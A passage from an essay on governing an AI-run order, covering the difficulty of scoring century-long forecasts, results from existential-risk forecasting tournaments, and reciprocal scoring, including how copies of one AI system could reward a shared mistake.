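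AI systems might also think of dangers that people have missed, which may be one of their best uses. But the safeguards used for lock-in could make such dangers harder to find. Checking new systems against the original AGI can show whether their goals have changed, but it can't reveal a danger that the original never considered. Copies of one system will tend to overlook the same things. An AI-run order would do better to consult several systems that different people built from different data, even if it trusted only one of them to enforce the law.

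If society ever reached technological maturity, new inventions would stop adding to the list, but the AI-run order would first have to survive the period when inventions were arriving fastest.

### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Forecasters improve by comparing their forecasts with what happened. A 100-year forecast made in 2030 can't be scored until 2130, when the system that made it will be long obsolete. Making a new forecast every year would not help much, because the hundred or so forecasts scored by 2230 would overlap and cover only two separate centuries.

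Even when the outcome is known, it may hardly distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right should raise the sceptics' chance from 50% to only about 56%, because both groups thought a catastrophe unlikely. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the concerned group, but it would come too late to be useful.

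#### Short-range accuracy as a substitute

One alternative is to trust the long-range views of people who do well on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists a possible link between short-range accuracy and long-range forecasts among the things the organizers of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wanted to investigate. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

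By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their scores give no reason to prefer either group's views about the rest of the century.

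A clear winner would not have settled the matter either, because the forecasts looked at most about three years ahead. Someone can be good at predicting next year's AI benchmarks without knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Even if the most accurate forecasters had also given the lowest estimates of long-range risk, those estimates could still have been wrong.

The 22 participants in the institute's study of AI risk took a more targeted approach, looking for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would, on average, most change their views about the risk. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20% might expect to raise their estimate to 30% if a certain event happens by 2030. If they give the event a 10% chance, then to be consistent they should lower their estimate to about 19% if it doesn't happen. Questions like this can be used to check whether people revise their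 views as they said they would. But the link between the event and the catastrophe in 2100 remains a judgment that no one can score in time.

#### Scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another

Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so it can be used without knowing the outcome. A simple version would take the median forecast m of a separate group and give each forecaster a score of (f − m)², where f is the forecaster's own number and lower is better. This is the Brier score with the group's median in place of the outcome.

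*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explains why this would reward accuracy. Several teams try to guess one another's answers without coordinating, so each needs an answer it can expect the others to choose. If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the natural choice is the most accurate answer they can find.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and some to predict the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try as hard as they do under ordinary scoring. It doesn't show that the method works for forecasts a century ahead, where people may have little real knowledge to share.

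Reciprocal scoring can also reward a shared mistake. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk, but everyone expects everyone else to say 1%. Those who say 1% get a perfect score, and the one person who says 5% gets a penalty of 0.0016. Copies of a single AI system would predict one another almost perfectly whether or not they knew anything about the future. An AI-run order could make the method more useful by drawing its forecasters from systems with different designs and data, and from people outside the government who have no reason to repeat the official view.

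In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using the method to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, for long-range scenarios and for judging which measures would reduce risk. They acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead, but argue that the expected number of lives saved would still be massive. Five years' warning of the crop disease, instead of three, would cut the loss from 70 to 50. It would prevent the loss completely if farmers could replace the crops in five years or had done half the work in advance.
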